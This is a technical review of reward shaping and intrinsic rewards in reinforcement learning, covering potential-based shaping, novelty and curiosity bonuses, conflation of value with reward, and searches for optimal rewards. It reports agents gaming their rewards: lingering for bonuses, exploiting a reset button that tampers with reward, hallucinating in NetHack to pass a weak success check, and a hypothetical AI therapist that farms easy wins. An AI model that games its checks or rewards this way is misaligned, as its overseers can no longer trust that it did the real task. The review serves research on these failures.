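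Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a potential may change over time as long as the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the potential that state had when the agent arrived. Suppose the agent is still learning the potential, and the doorway's value falls from 0.101 when the agent enters to 0.05 by the time it leaves. If the designer subtracts the new value, the agent gains 0.1 on entry, loses only 0.05 on exit and keeps the difference.

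In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any reward into a potential by learning a potential that also depends on the agent's actions. Forbes and colleagues report that Behboudian and colleagues later found a flaw in this method, which protects the best choice for the first action of an episode but not necessarily for later ones.

**Episodes must not end at a non-zero potential.** Suppose an agent at potential 0 can end the episode either by reaching the goal, which has a reward of 1 and a potential of 0, or by entering a dead end with a potential of 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the dead end gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. No later step subtracts this reward, so the agent gets more from the dead end than from the goal. Grzes solved this in 2017 by setting the potential to 0 whenever an episode ends, whatever state the agent is in.

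**The learner has to get near the optimum.** The theorem compares the returns of policies, but a half-trained agent may not have found a good policy yet. By Wiewiora's equivalence, an agent that stops learning early still has some of the designer's initial guess in its estimates. If that guess is too low for some cell, a greedy agent may avoid the cell and never correct the estimate.

Even if an agent reaches the optimum, the theorem does not rule out that it has learned a proxy, because "go to the lamp" and "go right" still earn equal returns in training after potential-based shaping.

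### Novelty bonuses as loans

A novelty bonus depends on where the agent has been, and often on its whole training history, so the designer can't write it as a fixed potential for each state. Forbes and colleagues get round this by treating the bonus as a loan. The agent receives its intrinsic reward as usual until the last step of the episode, when it repays everything:

F′_t = F_t before the last step

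F′_(N−1) = −(γ^(1−N)F₀ + γ^(2−N)F₁ + … + γ^(−1)F_(N−2)) at the last step

Here F_t is the original bonus at step t and N is the number of steps. The powers of γ compensate for discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the first step of a 100-step episode subtracts about 2.7 from the reward at the last step, which cancels the bonus after discounting. The intrinsic return is then zero for every policy, so the environmental reward alone determines which policy is best.

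The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. This holds for most novelty bonuses but fails for most versions of "empowerment", a reward for being able to influence many possible futures. The proof also requires the episode to end, because otherwise the bonus is never offset.

Forbes and colleagues call this method potential-based intrinsic motivation. A more general version can subtract each bonus from the agent's reward earlier, for instance ten steps after the agent receives it. They prove that every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies is equivalent to some schedule for subtracting bonuses in this way.

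They tested the schedules in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The environment pays 1 for reaching the goal. The intrinsic reward for a square is α/n, where n counts the visits in the current episode. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting one step costs at most 0.005 of discounted environmental reward, while the second count on a square pays 0.0125. An agent that maximises the combined reward should therefore dawdle, and the trained agents did:

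| Intrinsic reward | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | did not converge | 635 |
| Ordinary bonus | 6.1 million | 62 |
| Repaid at the end | did not converge | 635 |
| Repaid at the end, average bonus subtracted | 1.3 million | 51 |
| Repaid after ten steps | 1.2 million | 38 |

The plain repayment failed although its guarantee is as strong as the others'. It makes the end of every episode, where the goal is, look terrible to the agent. The agent would eventually unlearn this association, but not within the 10 million steps of training. Subtracting the average bonus reduces the problem, but the agent still took 51 steps, compared with 38 for the agent that repaid sooner. Preserving the best policy therefore didn't ensure that training found it.

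A bonus that is later subtracted encourages exploration only until the agent learns to expect the subtraction. Forbes and colleagues therefore delay the subtraction, so that the agent follows the bonus in the short term and discards it later. In a milder setting of the same task, the agent whose bonus was subtracted at the end learned more slowly than the one with an ordinary bonus. They suggest that it learned to ignore the bonus too early.

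The drawback grows in harder environments. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with long episodes and very rare rewards, to test the methods that later take back the bonus and one that fades it to zero during training. None did better than an ordinary novelty bonus with no guarantee.

Their replacement reduces the bonus only when it would make a worse action look better than the best one, and only by enough to prevent that. The agent can therefore keep some intrinsic reward permanently, and the method outperformed the ordinary bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. But the ideal version uses the true optimal values, while the working version has to use the critic's estimates of them. In a game with very rare rewards, those estimates are likely to be poor early in training, when the agent relies most on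 its bonus.

### When a useful step counts as an end in itself

People who write rewards often pay for progress directly, without charging the agent for going back. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that even a small payment of this kind can make the optimal agent do as badly as possible. They judge policies by their average reward per step over the long run, with no discounting, in an environment with three states:

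- In the common state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- At the useful step, the reward is −1. The agent can stay or move on to the goal.
- At the goal, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/98, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 98 steps in the common state, one at the useful step and one at the goal. It earns 19 in 100 steps, or 0.19 per step, the best possible average. An agent that stays at the useful step forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

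The useful step has a low reward but a high value. Compared with an agent in the common state, an agent there has skipped a wait of 98 steps, each worth 0.19, so its value is 98 × 0.19 = 18.62. The goal's value is 20 − 0.19 = 19.81. Now suppose the designer's reward is 90 per cent true reward and 10 per cent value:

| State | True reward | Value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
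| Useful step | −1 | 18.62 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.98 |

The best policy under the mixed reward goes to the useful step and never leaves, because staying there earns 0.96 per step, while a full round earns 0.96 + 19.98 = 20.94 in 100 steps, or about 0.21 per step. This policy's true average is −1, even though the mixed reward is still far higher at the goal than anywhere else.

Marklund and colleagues call this mixing conflation and write it, up to shifting and rescaling, as

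mixed reward = (1 − β)r + βV\*

where β is the degree of conflation. Their theorem is that for any minimum degree, however small, there are environments of this kind in which the optimal agent gets stuck. The order matters here, because the degree comes first and the environment second. With M = 20 and ε = 1/98, anything below about 6 per cent is harmless. As the wait gets very long, this threshold approaches 1/M, so with a prize of 1,000 even a mixture of 0.2 per cent can be enough.

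The proof in the extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses stricter limits, with M above 9/β² and ε below β/3. For 10 per cent conflation (β = 0.1), it requires a prize M above 900, although 20 is enough in the example.

The result holds only if the high reward is hard to revisit and the agent can often occupy a state with low reward but high value. Shortening the wait to 15 steps raises the threshold to about 13 per cent, so the agent with a 10 per cent mixture completes the task again. Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem only for their three-state example, and they expect real learned rewards to fit their definition of conflation only loosely.

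They give the hypothetical case of an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Resisting a compulsion for a minute is a useful step towards a cure, and a patient can repeat it indefinitely, but a cured patient stops coming. A therapist rewarded for each short success might therefore keep producing them and never attempt the longer ones that a cure requires.

Potential-based shaping would avoid the trap because it rewards changes in value. Staying at the useful step does not change the value, so the agent would receive only the true reward of −1.

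#### How reward learning makes this mistake

The mixed reward can be learned from human preferences instead of written by hand. In a common method, popularised by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a model learns a reward function that explains their choices. The method assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward, but people also care about where a clip ends. In an example from *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a robot in a grid earns reward only when it reaches a treasure. Two clips that stop short of the treasure contain no reward, yet most people would prefer the one in which the robot moves towards it.

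Marklund and colleagues model a person who judges a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its final state. If two clips start in the same state and last one step, that state contributes equally to both, so the person's choice depends on the values of the two final states. The learning method treats these values as rewards. With unlimited comparisons of this kind linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In the three-state example with ε = 1/98, the agent then gets stuck whenever M exceeds about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

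A similar failure may have occurred in practice. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. The learned reward was high while it climbed. Marklund and colleagues plausibly interpret this as conflation, but their evidence is a video, not a controlled test. In Private Eye, an agent moved back and forth under a suspect's window without catching him, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a different error, a learned reward for almost catching him.

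As a remedy, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) proposed fitting a reward function and a value function to people's choices at the same time, so that the model can attribute a preference for a promising position to value rather than to reward. The method would have to separate the two very accurately in environments where mixing a little value into the reward is enough to trap the agent.

Another approach is to learn the advantage of each action and use it as the reward. Knox and colleagues noted in 2024 that this preserves the best policies if the learned advantage is exact, but agents trained on approximate advantages did poorly in their experiments. The shaping theorem may explain this. The exact advantage is the true reward plus a shaping reward with V\* as its potential, and the shaping reward cancels around any loop. Errors in a learned advantage need not cancel, so an agent can collect the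 same overestimate each time it repeats a loop. A wrong potential is safer than a slightly wrong advantage because the potential's errors still cancel.

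## Experiments that add a built-in dense reward

Proofs about best policies leave open what agents learn in practice. To find out, researchers train agents on the sparse reward plus a dense one and record how often they finish the task. The dense reward in most of these experiments is an intrinsic reward for exploring:

total reward = environmental reward + λ × intrinsic reward

The designer chooses the weight λ. If λ is too small, the agent may never find the goal, and if it is too large, the agent may earn more reward by exploring than by reaching the goal.

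### Rewards for novelty and surprise

A novelty bonus based on visit counts often adds a reward of 1/√n for the nth visit to a state. This works in a small grid, but in a video game almost every screen differs from all earlier ones by a few pixels, so nearly every count stays at one.

A prediction-error reward, often called curiosity, needs no counts. The agent trains a second network, f, to predict what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of the mistake:

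r = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_(t+1))‖²

Here x_t is the observation, a_t is the action, and φ condenses the next observation into a shorter list of numbers. A familiar corridor becomes predictable and stops producing reward, while a door that the agent has never opened still produces it. In a variant called random network distillation (RND), the agent trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose random weights never change. The copying error is large for observations unlike any the agent has seen.

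In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents only for prediction error in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents got no signal that a game had ended, because staying alive is enough to score well in some games. The better of two versions outscored a random player in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, hitting more bricks makes the remaining pattern harder to predict, so curiosity and the score go together. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity helps agents score because game designers arrange new sights along the way to success.

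In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curiosity-driven agents did worse than random agents. In Pong, games grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent kept the ball bouncing instead of winning points.

The bonus is most useful when the task reward is very hard to find. In a maze of nine rooms, the agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 for reaching it. PPO with this reward alone never found the goal in any trial, while agents that also had the curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. In five Atari games with sparse rewards, the bonus raised the average score in four and lowered it in Private Eye, from about 5,020 to 3,040. However, each game had only three runs, and nobody tuned the weight. The average in Venture rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, which is consistent with only one of the three runs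 scoring.

### The noisy television

A prediction-error bonus shrinks only if the agent can learn to predict better. Suppose a screen has 200 pixels, each randomly on or off with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which leaves an error of length √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07, however long the agent trains.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses such a screen in a grid world of 30 by 30 cells. Half the cells show fresh noise on each visit, the other half are predictable, and the agent starts on the noisy side. After 35,000 steps, an agent with a plain prediction-error reward still had an average error of about 7.1 on the predictable cells. That is as large as the unavoidable error on the noisy cells, so its model had learned almost nothing about the predictable half.

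Burda and colleagues tested whether such noise would keep an agent from its task. They put a television in the nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent still received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and it trained on that reward plus curiosity. The television drastically slowed learning, but some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues don't report how many. They had not seen this distraction in their games and built the maze to produce it.

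We can't tell from the slowdown whether watching television was the best policy under the combined reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 per step that continues forever is worth 1, the same as reaching the goal immediately. Watching television would be the better choice if the permanent bonus were larger, whereas an agent distracted by a smaller one would not have learned enough yet.

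*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) later found a milder effect. A noisy television reduced the success rate of PPO with an RND bonus by about 11 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for a goal-conditioned method. The PPO agent also spent two to four times as much of each episode in the television room, so its success rate alone would not have shown most of the distraction. The television expanded the maze to only 371 states, and the agent visited 91 per cent of them, so it may have been running out of new pictures.

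*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the underlying fault as confusing uncertainty that an agent can reduce by collecting more data with uncertainty that it can't. The paper proposes rewarding improvement in prediction instead of prediction error, because a model does not get better at predicting pure noise.

Noise is harder to avoid when it comes from an action the task requires. *CIG* (2026) includes a button puzzle in which pressing the centre button also recolours part of the picture at random. The colours are irrelevant to the puzzle, but an agent that maximises prediction error could keep toggling that button forever and never try the other combinations.

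### Lowering the bonus when it costs task reward

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) found that an exploration bonus can help or hurt in ordinary Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, PPO with an RND bonus did much better than PPO with the game score alone. In James Bond, where rewards are easier to find, adding the bonus made PPO do much worse. Over 61 games, a run with the bonus had a 0.49 probability of beating a run without it, so in an unfamiliar game the bonus was about as likely to hurt as to help.

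Their remedy, called EIPO, trains two policies side by side. One trains on the game score alone and the other on the score plus the bonus. Ideally, the second policy would have to score as much as the best possible score-only policy. Nobody knows that best score, so the method uses the current score-only policy as a stand-in. The mixed policy then maximises

(1 + α) × game score + λ × bonus

and from time to time the method updates α:

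α ← α − b × (score of mixed policy − score of score-only policy)

Suppose the step size b is 0.01, the mixed policy scores 80 and the other policy scores 100. The difference is −20, so α rises by 0.2 and the game score has more influence. If the mixed policy scores higher, α falls and the bonus has more influence. The method estimates these differences from shared experience, assuming the two policies behave similarly.

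In a small test map, the agent earned a reward of 1 for every step it spent at a goal near the top, while coloured dots appeared in new places along a bottom corridor in each episode. The dots had no value except novelty. Agents with a fixed bonus pursued the dots and did worse than agents with only the task reward. EIPO did better than both. Its α fell for the first half-million steps, while the agent was exploring, and rose after about a million, once the agent had found the goal.

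Across the 61 games, a run with EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating a score-only run and a 0.59 probability of beating a simpler method that faded the bonus on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, but in Carnival it fell near the end, just as the score jumped. The agent needed more exploration late in that game, when a fixed schedule would have been reducing the bonus.

"Distraction" may be too simple a name for the harm, however. When Chen and colleagues varied the weight of the ordinary bonus in James Bond, agents with a large bonus outperformed agents with a small one. EIPO's gains were also less consistent when it used a different curiosity reward. And the method cannot detect or correct a loss of score when neither of its two policies is finding the reward.

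### How bonuses change the way agents play

Two agents can earn the same score in different ways, so Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, recorded where agents went. They used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds that give a reward only at the end of a successful episode. They compared three bonuses: a visit count, a prediction error, and an entropy bonus that rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. They trained each agent with and without a correction that later subtracts the bonus, which in theory preserves the best policies.

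Their measure, policy divergence, compares the share of time that two agents spend on each square. It runs from 0 for identical shares to 2 for no overlap. If an agent spends a tenth of its time on different squares from an agent trained without a bonus, the divergence is 0.2. The averages were much higher:

| Bonus | Key and door | Empty room | Four rooms | Red and blue doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
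| Visit count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Visit count, corrected | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Entropy, corrected | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Prediction error | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Prediction error, corrected | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The correction raised the divergence in seven of the twelve comparisons. This doesn't refute the theorem behind the correction, because the agents had probably not reached their best policies. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues give their training length as 20.48 million frames in one place and as 10 million and 2 million in others. The settings they list multiply out to about 2 million.

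A large divergence also does not necessarily mean worse play. Agents without a bonus failed in two of ten runs on both door maps, so an agent that differs from them could be playing better. On a larger key-and-door map, only agents with a visit count learned the task. They did so in four of ten runs without the correction and six of ten with it.

The bonuses did the clearest harm in the four-room map, where agents could find the goal without help. All three plain bonuses lowered the average return there. Agents with the entropy or prediction-error bonus lingered in the early rooms, and even after training they searched rooms more than they needed to. In the two-door map, where the agent has to open the red door and then the blue one, the entropy agent learned to open the red door but then ignored the blue one.

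In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) trained agents for 40 million frames on similar maps and also saw entropy agents explore needlessly in easy ones. The visit count worked best when the agent received a compact description of the squares around it. It did badly on most maps when the agent received images, because the counting method couldn't pick out the details that mattered. So a bonus may fail because it measures novelty badly, even when seeking novelty would have led to the goal.

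### A capped reward and a button that satisfies it

Capping a dense reward limits how much task reward the best policy can give up for it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, used a reward modelled loosely on hunger to test whether a cap also protects an agent that is still learning.

The agents trained with PPO on two MiniGrid tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, again within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The reward is 1 − 0.9t/T for success at step t, where T is the time limit, and zero otherwise.

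Each agent also has three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each need is a number h between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount at each step. A new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1. In DoorKey, picking something up brings the need to grasp down to zero, and opening or closing a door does the same for the need to open. The intrinsic reward is the fall in the total drive D:

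D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

r_t = D_t − D_(t+1)

Picking up the key at the start of an episode lowers the drive by 0.5², which gives a reward of about 0.25. In some runs, Metoyer turned an otherwise useless action into a reset button that sets all three needs to zero. Using it is a simple form of reward tampering.

#### Why the task still pays more

The drive at the start is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Without discounting, the intermediate values of D cancel as in the shaping proof, so the intrinsic rewards over an episode of T steps add up to

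D₀ − D_T

D is never negative, so the total can't exceed D₀, which is 0.75. With discounting, the sum becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2)D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1)D_T

Everything after D₀ reduces the sum or leaves it unchanged, so the cap still holds.

Pressing the button repeatedly can't raise the agent's reward above the cap. Suppose the needs grow by 1/160 per step and the agent stands idle for 16 steps after a press. Each need rises from 0 to 0.1, which raises the drive to 0.03, so the agent loses 0.03 in reward. The next press only restores that 0.03.

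An episode without success therefore returns at most 0.75. In DoorKey, the shortest solution typically takes 17 steps, and success at that point gives a reward of 0.976, or about 0.83 after discounting with γ = 0.99, which already exceeds 0.75. An agent that presses the button first can also collect most of the 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task. At every growth rate used to train agents with a button, a route that used the button once or twice and then solved the task returned at least 1.46 on every layout, so the best policy is to press briefly and then finish the task.

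#### What the agents did instead

Metoyer ran each setting 20 times, with a different random seed each time. Some runs used advantage normalisation, a common PPO step that rescales the advantages in each small batch so that every batch has the same average and spread.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with button | Solved without button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
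| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, adding the button cut the number of successful seeds from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80. With normalisation on and needs growing at 1/160, agents with the button and the intrinsic reward did worse than agents with only the task reward, which succeeded in 11 of 20 seeds.

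The failed agents did not press compulsively. The median agent's choices all remained close to random, and it pressed on 6 to 27 per cent of steps, depending on the setting, compared with about 14 per cent for a random policy. These near-random choices were enough to keep the needs low and collect 93 to 96 per cent of the cap. The agents usually picked up the key, but they opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent of episodes.

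Few of the 80 DoorKey agents drifted, because most never learned the task. All but one reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 27,000 of 2 million steps. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first. The intrinsic reward kept the others from learning it.

#### Why the learner might fail

Metoyer offers an untested explanation. A nearly random agent already collects most of the intrinsic reward, so it has little to gain except by timing its presses better. Each press earns its reward immediately, while the goal reward is rare. When PPO rescales the advantages in a batch, the frequent relief may determine the scale and mask the occasional success.

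Pressing the button also destroys the guidance that the intrinsic reward used to give. Opening the door with a need of 0.5 gives a reward of about 0.25, but after a recent press the need might be 0.05, and the reward is then only 0.0025. Lost guidance can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no guidance solved 11 of 20 seeds in DoorKey with normalisation on and all 20 in KeyCorridor, far more than agents with the button. With normalisation off, agents with only the task reward never solved DoorKey, so the loss of guidance might be enough to explain the result in that case.

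#### A price on each press

Metoyer then charged for the button, in DoorKey with needs growing at 1/160 and normalisation on:

| Price per press | Seeds solved | Typical episode length | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 635 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 627 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 35 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 22 | 0.0% |

A rough calculation suggests why the result changes so sharply between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 per press. A random agent presses on one step in seven, so its discounted number of presses over a full episode is about 14. At 0.01 each, the presses subtract only 0.14 from the roughly 0.7 that such an agent collects from its needs. At 0.1 each, they subtract 1.4, so acting at random loses reward overall. The penalty matters because it makes unproductive behavior lose reward, even though solving the task was already the best policy.

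With a penalty of 0.1, the agents still learned more slowly than they did without a button, and 7 of the 20 kept pressing it at least once per episode.

#### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of the main experiments, and the results did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses. One of those 9 was that agents would keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer expected 3 of 20 seeds to solve the task, but all 20 did.

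Agents without a button sometimes "farm" the key, dropping it and picking it up again to relieve the need to grasp. In DoorKey with normalisation on, farming became more common as needs grew faster, rising from none of 20 seeds at a growth rate of 1/160 to 18 of 20 at 1/30. Farming didn't benefit the agents overall, because the other two needs stayed high while they handled the key. Metoyer expected agents to farm less if they started near the goal early in training, but 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 otherwise. A formula for how tempting farming should be also failed to predict which agents would farm.

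Contrary to another prediction, farming did not persist in KeyCorridor. In the runs where needs grew fastest, repeated pick-ups reached a median peak of 28 per episode early in training, but almost every agent then stopped farming and solved the task. The agents briefly followed the dense reward and then returned to the environmental one, although neither reward had changed.

The remaining failures included predictions that larger bonuses would cause more farming, that refilling needs would speed up learning, and that agents with the button would partly learn the task before losing it.

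This single-author preprint tests one learning algorithm in two small grid worlds. Metoyer did not vary the PPO setting that encourages random choices, which is an important omission because the failed agents behaved almost randomly. The comparison with solving routes came after the experiments and assumes a view of the whole map, but the agents saw only a seven-by-seven patch. The difference between 2 and 71 successes is too large to be chance, but it might depend on these settings.

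### Two rewards that produced an exploit together

A dense reward can also help an agent exploit a fault in the environmental reward. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found a case of this in NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a new dungeon each time. They used the language model Llama 2 to compare pairs of the game's text messages and pick the one that described better play. A reward model trained on these choices gave the agent a score for each message, with lower scores for repeats within an episode. Messages such as "The door opens." scored well because they suggest progress to come.

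Agents trained on the dense reward alone achieved higher game scores than agents trained on the game score.

Klissarov and colleagues then added the dense reward to a very sparse one, which gave 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Agents with the sparse reward alone made no useful progress. Agents with both rewards succeeded in about 30 per cent of episodes, but they almost never left the first level.

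The agent had learned to complete the task by hallucinating. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, killed it and ate the corpse, which made it see monsters as other characters. It then stayed near a monster, without attacking even if the monster attacked first, and waited for the monster to look like the oracle. The game's check tested only the appearance of nearby characters, so it marked the task as complete.

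Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because neither reward produced the exploit alone. But the sparse environmental reward had the fault from the start, and agents that trained on it alone lacked the skill to reach the exploit. Adding the dense reward taught agents to survive and fight. By the end, they were following the environmental reward exactly as the programmers had written it. This is therefore a case of a faulty environmental reward, not of drift towards the dense one.

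A small change in the dense reward changed the outcome. When the researchers reworded their instructions to Llama 2 but kept roughly the same meaning, agents went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. With the original wording, agents also learned the task when success counted only if they were not hallucinating, but their success rate was lower.

### What an added reward can test

In all these experiments, the designers put the dense signal into the reward that the agents trained on, so the experiments can test only the kind of drift in which a policy optimises the dense part of its reward.

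Even for that kind, they rarely remove the added reward, which would be the direct test. Kayal and colleagues came closest. They trained some agents for 25 million frames only on a reward for developing distinguishable skills, then for 15 million on the task reward. These agents earned lower returns than ordinary PPO agents, but the PPO agents had trained on the task reward for all 40 million frames. The gap could therefore come from a lasting effect of the old reward, less training on the task reward, or both. Metoyer penalized use of the button from the start of training, which shows how to prevent the failure but doesn't test whether an agent that has already settled into it would recover.

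## Dense rewards produced by evolution, search and learning

People wrote most of the dense rewards in those experiments by hand. A designer can also use a search that trains an agent on each candidate reward and keeps the candidate whose agent does best at the real task. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) defined the goal of such a search in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, and later work calls the problem of finding this reward the optimal reward problem.

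The problem has four parts: a learning agent A, a set of possible reward functions, a range of environments, and a fitness function F that scores the agent's whole life in an environment. The optimal reward function is

r\* = argmax_r E[F(life of agent A when it learns from r)]

where the average runs over the environments. The agent learns from r alone. It never receives F, which only decides which r wins, so F plays the part of the environmental reward. Because the formula refers to a particular agent, a different learning algorithm or a shorter life can change which reward is best.

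### A thirst that helps an agent eat

The agent in their first experiment lived for 75,000 steps in a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal added 1 to its fitness, and drinking added nothing. But the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The corners are at least five moves apart, so even an agent that walked straight from the water to the food could eat on arrival only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

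Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one won:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Has just eaten | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Fitness depends only on eating, but under this reward a hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 per step if it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst had such a penalty. Drinking ends the extra penalty, so the agent gets immediate feedback that the drink was worthwhile, while it eats only later, after a walk.

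The penalty had to be about the right size. Some other reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much more of their lives, but those agents ate too rarely. They had drifted towards the dense part of their reward, and the search discarded the reward functions that caused this drift.

In a second experiment, agents had to open boxes to get food, and in one version no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The winning reward encouraged agents to open boxes even when there was no food. These agents practised during the first half of their lives and could eat as soon as food appeared, while agents with the best reward based only on eating still had to learn to open the boxes. The winning dense reward was the best for the whole lifetime, even though agents following it gained no fitness in the first half.

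### A reward that makes up for the agent's weaknesses

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that an agent can do better at the designer's goal by pursuing a different reward because that reward makes up for a limit in the agent, such as a short planning horizon or a poor memory. They conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a different reward.

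In one of their experiments, a simulated bird hunts worms in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The bird can't see a worm from a distance or remember which corridors it has already checked. Its internal reward is

β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state, so the second term rewards it for doing what it hasn't done lately.

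| Agent | β₁ | β₂ | Worms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 |
| Designer's goal as reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 |
| Best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 |
| Keeps track of where worms may be | – | – | 0.1153 |

The bird rewarded only for worms caught almost none. The best internal reward puts most of its weight on variety, and a bird given that reward scored about 65 per cent as well on the designer's objective as a bird with a proper memory.

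Sorg and colleagues also tested birds that could see the worm but plan only a few steps ahead. With no planning, the internal reward made no difference. It helped at intermediate depths, sometimes as much as planning two steps further would have. It stopped helping at eight steps, which is enough to reach any worm.

#### When the same reward becomes a liability

Suppose worms now regrow immediately in the cell where the bird has just eaten. The bird could then stay there and eat at every step. Doing so earns only 0.147 per step under the internal reward, because c is 1 and the second term is zero. A tour of the three corridors takes 16 steps and earns about 0.93 per step from variety alone. The best policy under the internal reward therefore keeps touring and eats about once per tour.

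More learning won't correct this, because the bird is learning from the outdated reward. Correcting it requires a new search over rewards.

An internal reward can still work well when the surroundings change. In another pair of worlds, one had a dark room where the agent couldn't tell two cells apart, and the other had a fan that blew the agent away from the worm. In both worlds, the agent's model was wrong in one place, and the best internal reward penalised the agent for going where its predictions failed. In the windy world, the agent got 0.078 worms per step with the reward found in the dark-room world, compared with 0.081 with the best reward found for the windy world and 0.034 with the designer's goal. The reward carried over because the agent had the same weakness in both worlds.

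A learned reward may also stop working as the agent becomes more capable. In a fifth experiment, a two-jointed arm had to swing its tip above a line at height 0.5 as quickly as possible. The best reward found was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1 at every step, with no discounting. It sped up learning over the 50 episodes used for evaluation. But a stronger agent that could keep the tip at an average height above 0.1 without crossing the line would collect reward forever by never finishing. The arm may not be physically able to do this, but the search could not select against the flaw as long as its agents never managed to exploit it.

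### Learning a reward by gradient

Trying every candidate works for a reward with four numbers in it but not for a neural network with many thousands. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced the search with a gradient, so that one agent could improve its intrinsic reward as it trained. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent plays with its current policy, whose parameters are θ.
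2. An ordinary update moves the policy towards more total reward, environmental plus λ times intrinsic. This gives new parameters θ′.
3. The method estimates how a small change in θ′ would affect the environmental return alone.
4. It calculates how a small change in the intrinsic reward's parameters η would have altered the update in step 2, and so θ′.
5. It multiplies the two results and moves η in the direction that raises the environmental return.

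Steps 3 to 5 are the chain rule:

∇_η J_env = ∇_θ′ J_env × ∇_η θ′

For example, an agent might go left or right once, with an environmental reward of 1 for going right. Its intrinsic reward starts at zero. With a step size of 1, an average policy update raises its chance of going right from 50 to 56.2 per cent. If the intrinsic reward for going right had been 0.1, the same update would have raised that chance to 56.8 per cent, so the method increases the intrinsic reward for going right.

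Like a critic, the method needs some reward to start from. If an episode contains no environmental reward, step 3 in this basic form gives no direction for improving the intrinsic reward.

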